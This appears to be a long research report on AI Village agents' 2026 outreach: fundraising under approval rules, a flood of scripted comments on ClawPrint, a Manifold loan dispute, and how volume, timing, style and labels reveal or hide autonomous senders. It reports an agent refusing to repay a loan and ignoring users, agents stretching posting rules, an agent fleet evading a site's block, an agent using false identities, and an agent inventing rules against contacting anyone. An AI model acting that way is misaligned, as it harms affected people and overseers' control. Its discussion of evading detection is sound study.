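That day one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users care about which charities do the most good. It gave its model name and said it was part of a group "run by AI Digest". This was clearer than the email to Pike, which had named the model and the project but not the organisation behind them. However, the appeal cited "EA-aligned analysis" in favour of MSF without naming any, and these readers were likely to notice.

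Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) then posted two progress reports in an open discussion thread, from an account with "(bot)" after its name. Both seem to have ended up with negative scores. Readers may have disliked the AI author, the repeated appeals or the choice of charity, but we can't tell which from the scores. None of these forum posts broke the December rules as AI Digest reports them, because those rules cover only emails and GitHub comments.

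By the middle of the month, the agents needed approval to post on the forum. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) listed the forum, Reddit and GitHub as places where the agents had proposed outreach and were waiting for an answer. A bug caused part of the delay by losing every request from the approval tool's first day. Tekofsky fixed it the next day, but AI Digest still describes approvals as slow.

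Gemini 3.1 Pro published this update on DEV, a blogging site for software developers, and wrote that the agents were "actively permitted to post" on DEV and Twitter. Both are websites for humans, so posting there should require approval under Binksmith's description. This is the closest thing to a breach on record, though the staff may have given general permission for both sites, or the agents may have read the rule generously.

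On 15 April Tekofsky urged the agents to do more than post links. They made two videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would unlock at $500, and their campaign site grew to 29 pages. A supporter called Minuteandone tested much of this and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't do. Minuteandone also objected to a page that generated thank-you letters, writing "Feels kinda like your lying", because the letters weren't personal and the agents hadn't written them.

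The campaign ended on 24 April with $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30. The figures below come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's updates and AI Digest's summary.

| Date (2026) | Raised so far | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 |
| 14 April | $300 | No figure |
| Between 14 and 24 April | $320 | 12 |
| 24 April | $510 | 17 |

### Why the total fell

The agents of 2025 had raised $1,984, almost four times as much. In AI Village's account of the second campaign, Tekofsky gives two main reasons for the drop. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, and they lost interest once they could no longer write in the chat. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by 2026, when many people were using agents at work.

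She doesn't mention the outreach rules, but Kozobarich thinks they made it harder for the agents to reach donors, as did the agents' hesitancy about opening social media accounts. Kozobarich also faults the agents for how they used the freedom they had. They worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", and put more work into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding people to click on them.

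The approval tool seems to have made little difference to the total. The agents raised $300 in the twelve days before it and $210 in the ten days after. At the earlier pace they would have finished with about $550, still far below the 2025 total. The comparison is crude because a few donations can change the pace, and because Binksmith also corrected a mistake the agents had made on the day he introduced the tool. They had been celebrating because they thought the 2025 total was $232, the amount on a single donation page. Learning that they were well short of the record might have made them try harder, which would hide some of the tool's effect.

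The ban on unsolicited email had applied since December, so the comparison can't measure its effect. But email had done little for the first fundraiser, so the agents more likely lost donors on Twitter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hundreds of followers there in 2025, whereas GPT-5.4 had barely ten. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was right that the agents could post on Twitter freely, the rules don't account for the difference in followers.

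The staff's explanation is therefore better, though it rests on their impression of the audience, and nobody asked the 2025 donors why they didn't give again.

### 187,270 comments on ClawPrint

The rules probably had more influence on whom the agents addressed. Tekofsky reports that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. She attributes this to habit, because they had recently spent a week on the goal of contacting agents outside the Village. That goal began on 23 March, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), and left them with accounts on at least eight outside platforms.

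The agents started posting on agent platforms out of habit, but the exemption for AIs gave them a reason to continue. They could post there immediately, whereas they had to submit a request and wait before appealing to humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the agents as using such platforms "while we wait on those approvals", and mentioned The Colony, 4claw and ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents.

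When Tekofsky looked, ClawPrint had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. "Opus", most likely Claude Opus 4.6, had written all but 190 of the comments. Its total was about 56 comments for every post on the site, and more than 600 times the number of emails that the four Claude agents had attempted in the autumn of 2025.

Opus 4.6 must have used a script to post these comments, because AI Digest's profile of the model lists 73,609 computer actions in all its time in the Village, well under half the number of comments. The staff's test would have stopped this quickly if it had applied, since no reader gains substantial value from the fifty-sixth comment on a post, but the exemption has no limit on volume. By April, Opus 4.6 had written almost all the comments on someone else's website. The agents had written a field guide to consent in December, but Opus 4.6 joined the Village after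 that and may never have read it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents on these platforms were mostly having repetitive conversations with each other, and noted in its memory which threads to avoid. When it later condensed the memory, it rewrote this sensible note as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". It also tried Hacker News and LessWrong, where it learned that its writing did not look human.

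Contacting agents can still affect humans. Someone has to run each platform and store the comments, and some agent accounts have a person behind them. To verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents, Gemini needed a human to post a tweet. The person who did so later donated to the fundraiser.

A Village agent that writes only to another AI can also reach people, because that AI can pass the message on. During the March goal, something blocked the Village agents from submitting a comment on a government policy, and an outside agent helped them submit it. Governments invite such comments, so this was hardly spam, and the approval tool did not exist yet. But other messages could reach people the same way.

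### An event with a paid helper

In June the staff tried another way of putting a person between the agents and the public. They gave four agents $1,000 and a week of Larissa Schiavo's time to hold an event in San Francisco (AI Digest, *Organise an event!*, 2026). Schiavo, who had volunteered at the Dolores Park event a year earlier, could refuse the agents' requests or suggest alternatives.

Schiavo offered two venues on the first day, the agents picked one called The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. The agents relied on her local knowledge instead of emailing venues, which had not worked in 2025. They could also reach people through AI Digest's newsletter, whose readers had chosen to receive it. After the newsletter mentioned the event, signups stood at 37, and they eventually passed 70. GPT-5.5 ranked journalists to approach, but AI Digest's summary mentions no message to any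 of them.

Fifteen people came on 13 June, fewer than the 23 in Dolores Park. The outreach rules can't explain much of the difference, because the agents had reached more than enough people and most of those who signed up didn't come.

The agents also received unsolicited promotion. They had built a web page where guests could post haikus and headlines. Half an hour before the doors opened, Claude Opus 4.8 spotted two entries advertising something called "Harmonicans", and Gemini 3.1 Pro hid both.

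### Replies, a loan and agents that hold back

AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that from 6 July each agent had its own goal to maximise. The agents still produced a huge amount, but much of it went into files. By November, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a ledger of more than 54,000 jobs, and GLM-5.2 had collected over 81,000 "patterns" in an atlas of wellbeing. An agent told to maximise something can evidently stay busy without emailing strangers.

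The summer's worst dispute with outsiders began when Claude Opus 4.6 borrowed play money on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, and put it on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. AI Digest lists a post about the dispute titled "The Ṁ5,000 Loan" (Ṁ stands for mana, the site's currency). In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653, a follower of the Village, reconstructed the events of 6 and 7 August from the public recordings. According to floomf2653, Opus 4.6 at first meant to repay the loan, even after realising that it had hallucinated two of Sinner's titles. Then somebody broke into its account and sent away most of its mana.

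Other users wrote to ask for the lender's money back. GLM-5.2, whose goal was the agents' wellbeing, called this "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay even if someone gave it the full amount. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been relaying messages between Opus 4.6 and the users, didn't recognise one of its own messages and concluded that it had been hacked.

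floomf2653 blames GLM-5.2's framing for the refusal. The order of events supports this, but Opus 4.6 also had a goal that repayment would have hurt, and it gave that as a reason. Either way, the approval tool would have been little help. The users had written to Opus 4.5 through its Substack newsletter, so its answers to them were replies and needed no permission. Yet these people probably lost more time to the agents than Pike did, and one of them had lent an agent mana and not got it back.

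The GPT-5.6 models restrict their own outreach more tightly than their prompts do, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, an August 2026 staff post that compares the Village with the OpenAI agents that attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. One of the models, Luna, had the job of contacting other AI agents, which needs no approval, but it had filled its memory with its own rules against bothering or messaging anyone. The staff don't explain where the rules came from. They may have come from a general caution in the model, or from a few early notes that Luna kept copying forward, the way the Heifer story had spread through the agents' memories in 2025.

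The approval tool is the latest outreach rule the staff have announced. AI Digest's newest posts in late November 2026 were about research grants and the winners of a hackathon. By August the staff had also opened a side Village, where 11 agents work in a space that humans can enter. People who go there have chosen to deal with agents, and the agents' unapproved form would have offered roughly the same choice.

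## What volume, timing and writing style reveal about the sender

Pike knew from the sender's name and the notice at the bottom of the email that an AI had written to him. Without them, he would have had one polite message that arrived at 5:43 in the morning, and nothing to compare it with. Google could more easily notice a pattern because it handles the mail of every account at agentvillage.org. The operators of a website where the agents post can see everything an account does there, but none of its email. One of these observers might therefore easily recognize an undeclared agent that another would miss.

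### Emails per hour

Opus sent its first three emails on Christmas Day at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43 Pacific time, according to the log that Willison published. It kept up about the same pace until the Village closed at 2pm, sending 14 more, or one every 14 minutes on average.

The other agents' pace is less certain. The 157 acts in AI Digest's summary cover four days of about four hours each, or roughly ten an hour. That is about one an hour per agent if all ten shared the work equally. If Haiku sent all 157 emails, it finished one every six minutes, which a recruiter with a good template could also do.

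Both rates are far below Google's sending limits. According to Google, a paid Workspace account can send 2,000 messages in any 24 hours, or 1,500 with mail merge, a feature that sends one template to a list of people. An account that exceeds its limit may be unable to send new messages for up to a day.

| Sender | Emails per hour | Emails per day | Share of the 2,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus on Christmas Day | 4 | 17 in four hours | 0.9% |
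| Haiku, if it sent all 157 | 10 | 39 in four hours | 2% |
| Opus's pace, kept up day and night | 4 | 102 | 5% |
| Haiku's pace, kept up day and night | 10 | 235 | 12% |
| A person using mail merge | Hundreds | Up to 1,500 | 75% |

To reach Gmail's limit of 2,000 emails a day, an account would have to send one every 43 seconds around the clock. Claude Opus 4.6 averages one computer action every 47 seconds. At that speed, an agent using Gmail's web page could not reach the limit even if each email took a single click.

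Google has a second threshold for the mail its users receive. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up all the mail from a domain, so the agents' emails would count together. But the agents sent only 50 to 60 outreach emails on the domain's busiest known days, about 1% of the threshold. Many of those wouldn't have counted because they didn't go to personal Gmail accounts, whose addresses end in gmail.com or googlemail.com. Opus's first three emails on Christmas Day went to addresses at microsoft.com, python.org and golang.org.

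A sudden change in volume might be easier to spot than the volume itself. Opus's Sent folder held 73 messages at the end of Christmas Day. If AI Digest's daily figures are right, Opus had sent at least 40 of them since the kindness goal began and at most 33 in its first 19 working days in the Village, a rise from fewer than two emails a day to at least ten. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that suddenly doubling the volume can lead Gmail to slow a sender's mail or lower the sender's reputation, though the warning is meant for much larger senders. A jump in the week of Christmas may also be ordinary, since many people send most of their year's greetings then.

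Sage could have noticed the change too, since Google gives a Workspace administrator a report of how many messages each user has sent.

Complaints are a more sensitive measure for a small sender. Google asks senders to keep spam reports below 0.1% of their mail and never to let them reach 0.3%. A single report among 157 emails would be 0.6%, above both limits. But Abramov and van Rossum replied to the agent, and it is unknown whether anyone reported the mail as spam. A high rate would show only that people didn't want the mail, which is also true of plenty of mail that humans write.

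Volume revealed that a sender was automated only on ClawPrint, the blogging site for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 posted 187,270 comments there, or about 195 for every hour in its profile, which is one every 18 seconds. The true rate must have been higher, because the agent also did other things in those hours. No person types that fast for weeks, so the site's owner could easily see that the comments were automated. But a programmer could post as many with a simple script, so the volume doesn't prove that the sender was autonomous.

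Better models won't necessarily send fewer emails. In December, the agents could send emails only as fast as they could click through Gmail. An agent that writes a script can avoid that limit, as Opus 4.6 evidently did. But a more careful model may decide not to write to people at all, as GPT-5.6 Luna's rules against messaging anyone suggest.

### Office hours and 14-minute gaps

For most of its history, the Village ran on weekdays from 10am to 2pm Pacific time, according to Binksmith, and the agents' messages fit those hours. Opus wrote its first thank-you email at 11:22am. The following April, Gemini 3.1 Pro published *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* on the blogging site DEV (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) at 12:24pm on a Wednesday.

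After a few weeks, a mail provider or platform would see that an agent's account was silent for 20 hours a day and all weekend, but the account of a part-time office worker in California would show the same pattern. The agents kept their usual hours on Christmas Day, when most offices are closed, but a person might also send a thank-you note that day.

A recipient would need a longer correspondence to see any of this. Someone who answered an agent on a Friday afternoon might hear nothing until Monday at 10, and could easily assume the sender was a person who had gone home for the weekend.

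The staff, not the models, set the schedule, so another operator's agents might have a very different one. Binksmith hopes the Village will eventually run around the clock. An account that wrote to people every night for a month could hardly belong to one person, although a team could share it or schedule its messages in advance. Timing could become more revealing as agents improve, because capable agents are worth running for longer.

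The gaps between emails are harder to interpret. On Christmas Day, Opus's first two gaps were 14 and 15 minutes, and the rest averaged 14. Opus went through much the same steps for each email, which would explain the regularity. A person working through a list would stop for lunch or a phone call, so the gaps would vary more. But mail merge would have sent the whole batch within minutes, so Opus's pace looks more like a diligent person's than that of ordinary bulk-mailing software.

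But only two gaps are known, and an average can hide long pauses. The timestamps in AI Digest's dataset would show how regular the emails were. Even if the spacing were perfectly regular, Google would have little reason to object, since it advises high-volume senders to send at a consistent rate and avoid bursts.

The 14 minutes will probably get shorter. Opus needed four sessions to write to Pike because it kept ending them early, and a model that finished in one session would move on sooner.

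### Failed deliveries

The autumn emails were more unusual because most of the addresses didn't exist. Tekofsky thinks a "few dozen" of about 300 emails reached a person. If that means between 24 and 60, then 80–92% failed.

Google would have been the first to know about the failed deliveries, because a receiving server normally reports a failure to the server that sent the message. The organisations whose addresses the agents had guessed could also see the failed attempts in their own server records, but each would have had only a handful. A charity worker who received one of the delivered emails saw nothing wrong with it.

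Google may have seen a bounce rate much lower than 80%, because it would have recorded an email to an invented address as delivered if the receiving server accepted it. In the puzzle-game campaign, the agents noticed bounces from only about 7% of the emails Haiku and Opus 4.1 sent. Neither figure is a reliable bounce rate for the Village.

People also send mail that bounces. A business that writes to its customers for the first time in years will find that many have changed jobs. Address lists for sale are often worse, and Google tells senders not to buy them. A provider might be able to tell an old list from the agents' mail because the old addresses once worked, while most of the addresses the agents made up never existed. But spammers guess addresses too, so a provider that noticed the pattern would more likely suspect an ordinary spammer than an AI agent.

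The agents responded to bounces much as a marketer would. Google advises senders whose messages start to bounce to send fewer until the errors decline. The agents kept writing but switched to the kinds of address that seemed to work, such as those of wellness programmes.

By December, Opus was looking up real addresses in code repositories, and the problem had largely disappeared from its part of the campaign. It is unclear whether Haiku, which sent far more of the kindness emails, had also improved.

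Opus needed only one search technique to fix its high rate of failed deliveries, not much better writing or planning, so failure rates are a poor way to detect agents in future. Using real addresses instead of invented ones also meant that Opus's emails reached people, and at least three of them complained.

### Recurring features of the agents' prose

Opus's email to Pike mentions seven of his works in about 170 words. GPT-5.2's note to The Carpentries has the same structure on a smaller scale, thanking the staff for maintaining the lessons, supporting instructors and running workshops.

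The praise is also equally strong for everything. Pike's contributions are "extraordinary", Plan 9 is a "landmark achievement", and UTF-8 is among the most consequential things in modern computing. A colleague of Pike's would probably have preferred one of these to the others, or mentioned a bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the same way. In gemini-3-1-pro (2026), *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, the five donors are "incredible" and the agents "incredibly grateful". In the update on reaching $320, Gemini 3.1 Pro is "incredibly excited" and the charity's work is "incredible".

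Those two Gemini posts also share a layout. Each opens with "Hello again from the AI Village!", follows with a section whose title begins with "Navigating", and describes the restrictions on the agents as "fascinating". The rest of the wording is mostly different. Software can easily match messages from a mail merge, because their sentences are identical except for the names. To notice the resemblance between Gemini's posts, an observer would need both posts and a reason to compare them. Google describes bulk email as "similar messages to numerous recipients", and it is debatable whether texts like these are similar enough.

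The use of figures changed between 2025 and 2026. The autumn emails contained invented user numbers and testimonials. In two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) instead reported a "confirmed" $115 and a total of $65 that was "verified as of Day 367". The amounts match the rest of the campaign's record, but few human fundraisers would describe such small sums this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) had been much vaguer, citing "EA-aligned analysis".

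Some of the figures were still doubtful. Gemini told DEV's readers that a team of 12 agents was running the campaign. But Binksmith's opening message, which AI Digest reproduces, excluded the agents in the second chat room, and AI Digest's account of the fundraiser names only six participants, two of whom joined near the end. Twelve may have been the number of agents in the whole Village. DEV's readers could not have noticed the mistake, so an unsupported number helps identify AI writing only if the reader can check it.

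People have all of these habits too. Fundraisers write effusively, conference organisers list a speaker's achievements, and salespeople invent happy customers. The emails to Pike and The Carpentries would look normal among corporate thank-you letters.

### Twelve models, twelve styles

The project's own language analysis gives another reason to doubt that the agents share one style. In *The AI Village in Numbers* (September 2025), Tekofsky compared 12 models that had each run for between 2 and 286 hours. She used word lists to score how positive or negative their messages were, and measured vocabulary with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer and words repeat, so she plotted it against how much each model had written.

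The models differed on almost everything:

- GPT-5 wrote the longest sentences and never used contractions, while Claude Opus 4 wrote the shortest sentences.
- o3 had an unusually rich vocabulary for the amount it wrote.
- GPT-4o and o1 were the most positive, and Grok 4 the least.
- Some models used emojis and others hardly did, with no clear pattern.

GPT-5's formality would not have helped a reader recognise most of the other models. Tekofsky noticed that OpenAI's models came first on three measures she considered interesting: vocabulary, cheerfulness and formality. But she pointed out that half of the 12 models were OpenAI's, so this had a 12.5% chance (½ × ½ × ½) of happening by luck.

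The analysis compares the models with one another and not with people, so it can't show which features are unusual for a human. It also covers the group chat, where the agents write differently than in email. Opus decorated its progress reports on the Pike email with Christmas trees and used contractions in them, but the email itself has neither. Most chat messages were neutral in tone, unlike the thank-you notes.

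Vocabulary doesn't distinguish the emails from human writing either. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* uses a list of 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". Only one, "showcase", appears in the email to Pike. GPT-5.2's note has none, and neither do Gemini's updates on reaching $205 and $320. The list was designed to find trends in a sample of 490,000 web pages, where small differences add up, but a 65-word note is too short to show much difference.

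Pew found that these words have become more common on the web since ChatGPT's release. Whether AI wrote those pages or people have adopted its vocabulary, the words are now weaker evidence about any one sender.

### Can readers and software tell?

The December emails can't show whether people recognise an agent by its style, because recipients could see from the labels that an agent had written them. da_grift_shift, who complained that the emails "reek of vacuous sheen", was browsing the Village's website at the time, and people can easily find a text mechanical once they know a machine wrote it.

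Gemini 3.1 Pro's posts in April 2026 come closer to a test of whether writing style reveals the sender. AI Village reports that Gemini tried Hacker News and LessWrong and was "miffed" to find that its writing didn't look human. In its own account on DEV, Gemini instead says that Hashnode, another blogging site, deleted its draft for not meeting the community guidelines, and that Hacker News and the Effective Altruism Forum were off-limits because Binksmith had forbidden posts on sites that hadn't invited the agents. Both accounts may be true if Gemini tried Hacker News before Binksmith's instruction. Hashnode's reason doesn't mention AI, and Gemini was guessing that the site is hostile to automated content.

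LessWrong screens posts with software that looks for AI text, and is stricter with new users. The rejection may reflect the software more than the views of human readers. It also didn't depend on whether a person was in charge, since a newcomer who pasted in a chatbot's essay would have faced the same filter as Gemini. LessWrong's guideline allows AI help if writers spend at least one minute per 50 words, or about three and a half minutes for a text as long as the email to Pike.

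The EA Forum (2026) has more experience with such software. In July 2026 its moderators began automatically labelling posts with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. They had already been using it internally and found it "remarkably accurate". They sort the scores into four bands, from no label to "~Entirely AI Written", and expect to miss some posts that contain a little AI text.

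This is encouraging, but it's a judgement from practice, without error rates. Moderators hear from authors who object to a label but not from those whose AI-written posts got past both the software and the readers, so they could easily overestimate how much they catch. The kindness emails also tend to be much shorter than forum posts, which gives a detector less text to work with.

Even a very good detector of AI writing would raise many false alarms in ordinary mail. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 99% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and that one email in a hundred is AI-written. Among 10,000 emails, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 written by AI and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 written by people, so half of its flags would be wrong. If autonomous agents had sent one in ten of the AI-written emails, about 10 of the 198 flagged emails would have come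 from agents.

Human readers get better at recognizing AI writing with practice. In July 2026, the Hacker News moderator dang described an "arms race" in which readers develop an aversion to prose that sounds like AI, models adapt, and readers adapt again. He didn't claim to know where it would end. The EA Forum's policy describes AI writing as increasingly difficult to detect, even though its moderators trust the detection software.

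An exchange below dang's comment shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI wrote a short text. The user grayclhn suspected nothing at first and wrote a friendly, detailed answer to another user, westurner. Later, apparently after looking through westurner's comment history, grayclhn regretted having wasted time on "a clearly ai-written comment". westurner denied that AI had written it, and nobody settled the matter. Someone who receives a single email from a stranger has no such history to check.

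### AI writing and autonomous sending

Even perfect recognition of AI writing would leave open who decided to send the message. The two questions come apart in both directions:

| Example | Who chose the recipient | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| A founder has a chatbot write an email to an investor | A person | An AI |
| A marketer has an AI customise a pitch for 500 customers | A person | An AI |
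| Opus thanks Pike | An agent | An AI |
| An agent finds customers and sends them its operator's own letter | An agent | A person |

The first three cases could produce exactly the same text, and a detector of AI writing would flag all three. It would not flag the fourth, because a person wrote the letter. A law aimed at autonomous agents would concern only the third and fourth cases.

A commenter on the EA Forum's policy also objected that labels based on phrasing apply to someone who checks every claim and lets an AI do the wording, but not to someone who follows an AI's faulty reasoning and publishes it in their own words.

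Volume and timing can suggest that no person is sending each message, but the same is true of ordinary scripts and scheduled newsletters. To identify an agent, an observer would need signs that the sender was making decisions between messages, such as choosing new kinds of recipient after a failure. The agents made such a decision when they moved towards wellness programmes. Google could in principle have seen this in the list of addresses, though a sales team that changed its recipients after emails bounced would produce the same list.

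Small mistakes can reveal more about the sender than style does. Gemini dated its forum updates "Day 367" and "Day 371", using the Village's internal count, which means little to a stranger. DeepSeek shared a link that worked only on its own computer. A person checking these messages before they were sent would probably have fixed both mistakes, which suggests that nobody checked them. This isn't proof, since people also send colleagues links that work only on their own machines. A better model, or one more careful check by the same model, would remove mistakes like these.

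## Tracing an agent from a complaint, with and without a label

People could trace the email to Pike without analysing its prose, because the sender's address ended in agentvillage.org and the signature linked to the project's website. The website published what the agents had done. Willison posted a minute-by-minute reconstruction on 26 December, about a day after Opus clicked Send.

### From a screenshot to the agent's log

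Willison started from Pike's screenshot, which named AI Village. He looked for the email on the project's replay page, where visitors can watch past sessions, but couldn't easily find it. He then used his browser's developer tools, which list the files a page loads, and saw that the page was fetching what looked like full transcripts.

He saved everything the page loaded to one file with his own command-line tool. Then he had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, split up the file, search it for Pike's name and put the relevant records in order. This recovered Opus's four progress messages from Christmas morning.

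He was a little lucky. He had captured the replay of Day 265, but Opus counted Christmas as Day 268, so the page must have loaded more than the day it displayed.

The transcripts also confirmed that the signature was genuine. Anyone can type "AI Village" at the bottom of an email, but the subject in Opus's log matches the one in Pike's screenshot, apart from the added label, and the sending times match to the minute. Willison also learned from the log how Opus had found the address and who else it had thanked that morning.

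This openness evidently exposed the recipients' email addresses to anyone who viewed the page, since Willison redacted them before he quoted the log.

### Removing the aids one by one

Suppose Sage had wanted to hide. The table removes the aids to tracing in turn, and each row keeps the earlier removals.

| Removed | What Pike could tell | What Google could tell | What an outside investigator could tell |
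|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An AI in the AI Village wrote to him | Which customer owns the account, and what else it sent | The whole sequence, including other recipients |
| Notice and "From AI" label | The same, from the signature | The same | The same |
| Signature and model name | A stranger at an unfamiliar domain wrote to him | The same | The same, after looking up the domain |
| Domain | A stranger with an ordinary Gmail address wrote to him | The account's sign-ins and sent mail | What the email and its headers contain |
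| Public transcripts | The same | The same | The same |

Without the notice, Pike would have lost little except the warning that his replies would be public. The signature and the model's name matter more, because the text of the email never mentions AI. If a human name had replaced them, Pike would probably have taken the message for fan mail. He could still have found the project within minutes by looking up agentvillage.org, but few people investigate a polite thank-you note.

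The domain is the last remaining clue that leads an outsider to Sage. The headers of an email from an ordinary Gmail account show that Google sent it, but usually not the IP address of the sender's computer. The transcripts would still be online, but Pike would have no reason to look for them. Even Willison, who knew which website to search, had trouble finding the email.

An outsider therefore loses almost nothing if the transcripts are removed last. But if they had been removed first, Pike and Willison would have known which project was responsible and would have had to take Sage's word for whether a person had chosen Pike.

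Google would hold useful records in every case. It can link the agents' Workspace accounts to one customer. Free Gmail accounts would lack that link, but Google could still connect them if the agents signed in from the same rented servers. The company that supplies the model also receives every prompt, so Anthropic could in principle find the email's text among Sage's requests, if it keeps them long enough.

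Neither Google nor Anthropic has a reason to look until somebody complains, and Pike could not make them name a customer. An investigator with a court order might, but would have to know which company to ask. The headers would lead the investigator to Google, but nothing in an unsigned email would point to Anthropic.

Senders can also replace a true label with a false one. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that had used false identities with a software maintainer.

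### Where complaints get lost

An investigator who relies on complaints will hear about an agent's email only if it gets through several steps:

1. **It arrives.** Most of the autumn emails never reached a person.
2. **The recipient reads it.** Nobody knows how many of the kindness emails ended up in spam folders or went unread.
3. **The recipient recognises an agent.** In December the labels took care of this.
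4. **The recipient tells someone other than the sender.** Abramov and van Rossum are known to have complained only to Opus. If the operator had kept the agent's inbox private, nobody else would have seen two of the three known complaints.
5. **Somebody connects the report with others.** Hacker News users found further recipients by browsing the Village's website. Without it, Pike's post and van Rossum's "Stop" would have had no visible connection.
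6. **Somebody identifies the operator.** Here the signature and the domain did most of the work, and Binksmith's public reply confirmed the rest.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an undeclared agent sends 1,000 emails, 900 arrive, and people read half of those. If one reader in ten suspects an agent, and one in twenty of those says so publicly, the campaign produces about two public reports. With a clear label, all 450 readers would know an agent wrote the email, and the same reporting rate would produce about 22.

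The spam button has an advantage over a public post because Google collects the reports and could connect them. But clicking it only reports the email as unwanted, and the recipient can't add that an agent probably sent it.

### One public complaint in 157 messages

Pike's was the only widely seen complaint with a confirmed link to the Village. If the agents sent 157 messages that week, the lowest plausible total, that is one such complaint per 157 messages, or about 0.64%.

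Let p be the chance that any one message leads to a widely seen complaint, and assume the messages are independent. The chance of at least one such complaint among n messages is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1/157, this is 12% for 20 messages and 63% for 157. So even if that rate were exactly right, an identical campaign of 157 messages would draw no widely seen complaint more than a third of the time.

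The rate itself is very uncertain, because it rests on a single event. A standard 95% confidence interval for one event in 157 trials runs from about 0.016% to 3.5%, which changes the answer completely:

| Rate per message | Chance of a complaint in 20 messages | In 157 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.64% | 12% | 63% |
| 3.5% | 51% | Over 99% |

The interval doesn't account for how this campaign was unusual. Pike is famous, so thousands of people saw his post. If one of the craft bloggers had written the same words, hardly anyone outside their readership would have known. The campaign is also a biased example, because people started counting its emails only after the complaint made it notorious. The few dozen emails that reached people in the autumn drew no comparable protest.

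The label probably also raised the rate of widely seen complaints. Pike objected to a machine thanking him, which he would hardly have done if he had thought a person wrote the email. If removing the labels had cut the rate to a tenth, the chance of a widely seen complaint would have been about 1% for 20 messages and 10% for 157. The tenth is a guess, but it seems unlikely that hiding the AI would have made an angry post about AI more likely.

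It is also doubtful that recipients complain independently. Many of Opus's recipients were prominent programmers, and a public complaint from one could prompt others to look through their own inboxes. Complaints would then come in clusters. For the same average number of complaints, clustering makes it more likely that a campaign draws none.

### Declared agents with unnamed operators

The two emails that Schneier published on 2 September 2026 both came from self-declared agents, but neither identified an operator.

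The agent with $4.75 signed itself "Tenner". It wrote that its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The operator had thus required the agent to be honest about being an AI while keeping their own name out of its messages.

Tenner reported that it had set up its own mail server, so it did not need Gmail. It said it avoided buying a domain by using a free service that turns any IP address into a working hostname. Receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages, including those to Google and Proton Mail. A smaller host refused the seventh because a reverse lookup of the server's IP address did not return a matching hostname. Only the owner of the address can set up that record. Passing this check depends on how carefully the operator configured the server, not on whether the operator is human.

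The other email came from an agent with its own domain. The agent explained that it had relayed the message through another provider because most providers would not accept mail from its server. Both agents wrote about websites' barriers to automated sign-ups, which might mean that one person was behind both, but neither email mentions the other.

An investigator would have several places to ask:

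- **The hosting company.** Tenner's web address contains its server's IP address, which shows whose network it is on. That company should know who rented the server.
- **The cryptocurrency wallet.** Anyone can read its transactions, and if the operator funded it from an exchange, the exchange may know the operator's name.
- **The domain registrar and GitHub.** The second agent had accounts or registrations with both.
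- **Anthropic.** If Tenner really was a Claude instance, somebody was paying for the model.

Each of these companies could refuse to name a customer, and some customers may have given false details. Neither Schneier nor his commenters identified an operator.

The agents may not have acted on their own. When a commenter suggested that the senders might be people pretending to be autonomous AIs, Schneier answered "Possibly", adding that both emails "read like AI speak". Their style is evidence that an AI wrote them, but not that it acted without human direction.

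The agents that wrote to JayJay revealed more. One said it ran marketing for a company called Organ, so JayJay knew whom to complain to. The other named iLands, the platform it worked on, but not the customer or developer behind the agent. JayJay thought a human marketing consultant could have sent Organ's email. If the agent hadn't said it was an AI, he might never have suspected it.

Tenner complained that websites don't treat bots any better for declaring themselves. This gives operators a reason to drop the label, since their bots would face the same CAPTCHAs without it and fewer recipients would know to object.

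### A fleet traced through public logs

Investigators can sometimes find undeclared agents without waiting for a complaint. In autumn 2026 AI Digest announced the winners of a "Swarmchasing Hackathon" under the subtitle "The first known Chinese fleet of agents". That fleet is almost certainly the one the Swarmchasers traced in October. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026) describes the Swarmchasers as a loose group of researchers who met at an AI hackathon.

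The agents were trying to get data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, on which entrances people use at parks, zoos and hospitals. After Amap blocked them, they turned to urlquery, a security service that opens suspicious links in a remote browser and publishes a record of each scan. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports 2,048 scans between 28 September and 4 October, 1,810 of them on the last day.

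The scans showed the activity but not who was behind it, so the researchers combined several kinds of evidence:

- **Inbox records.** The agents' programs sent results to temporary inboxes on a service that reveals which IP address and software created each one. Of 16 inboxes that the researchers could read, 15 came from Tencent Cloud, and a script had created 13 of those.
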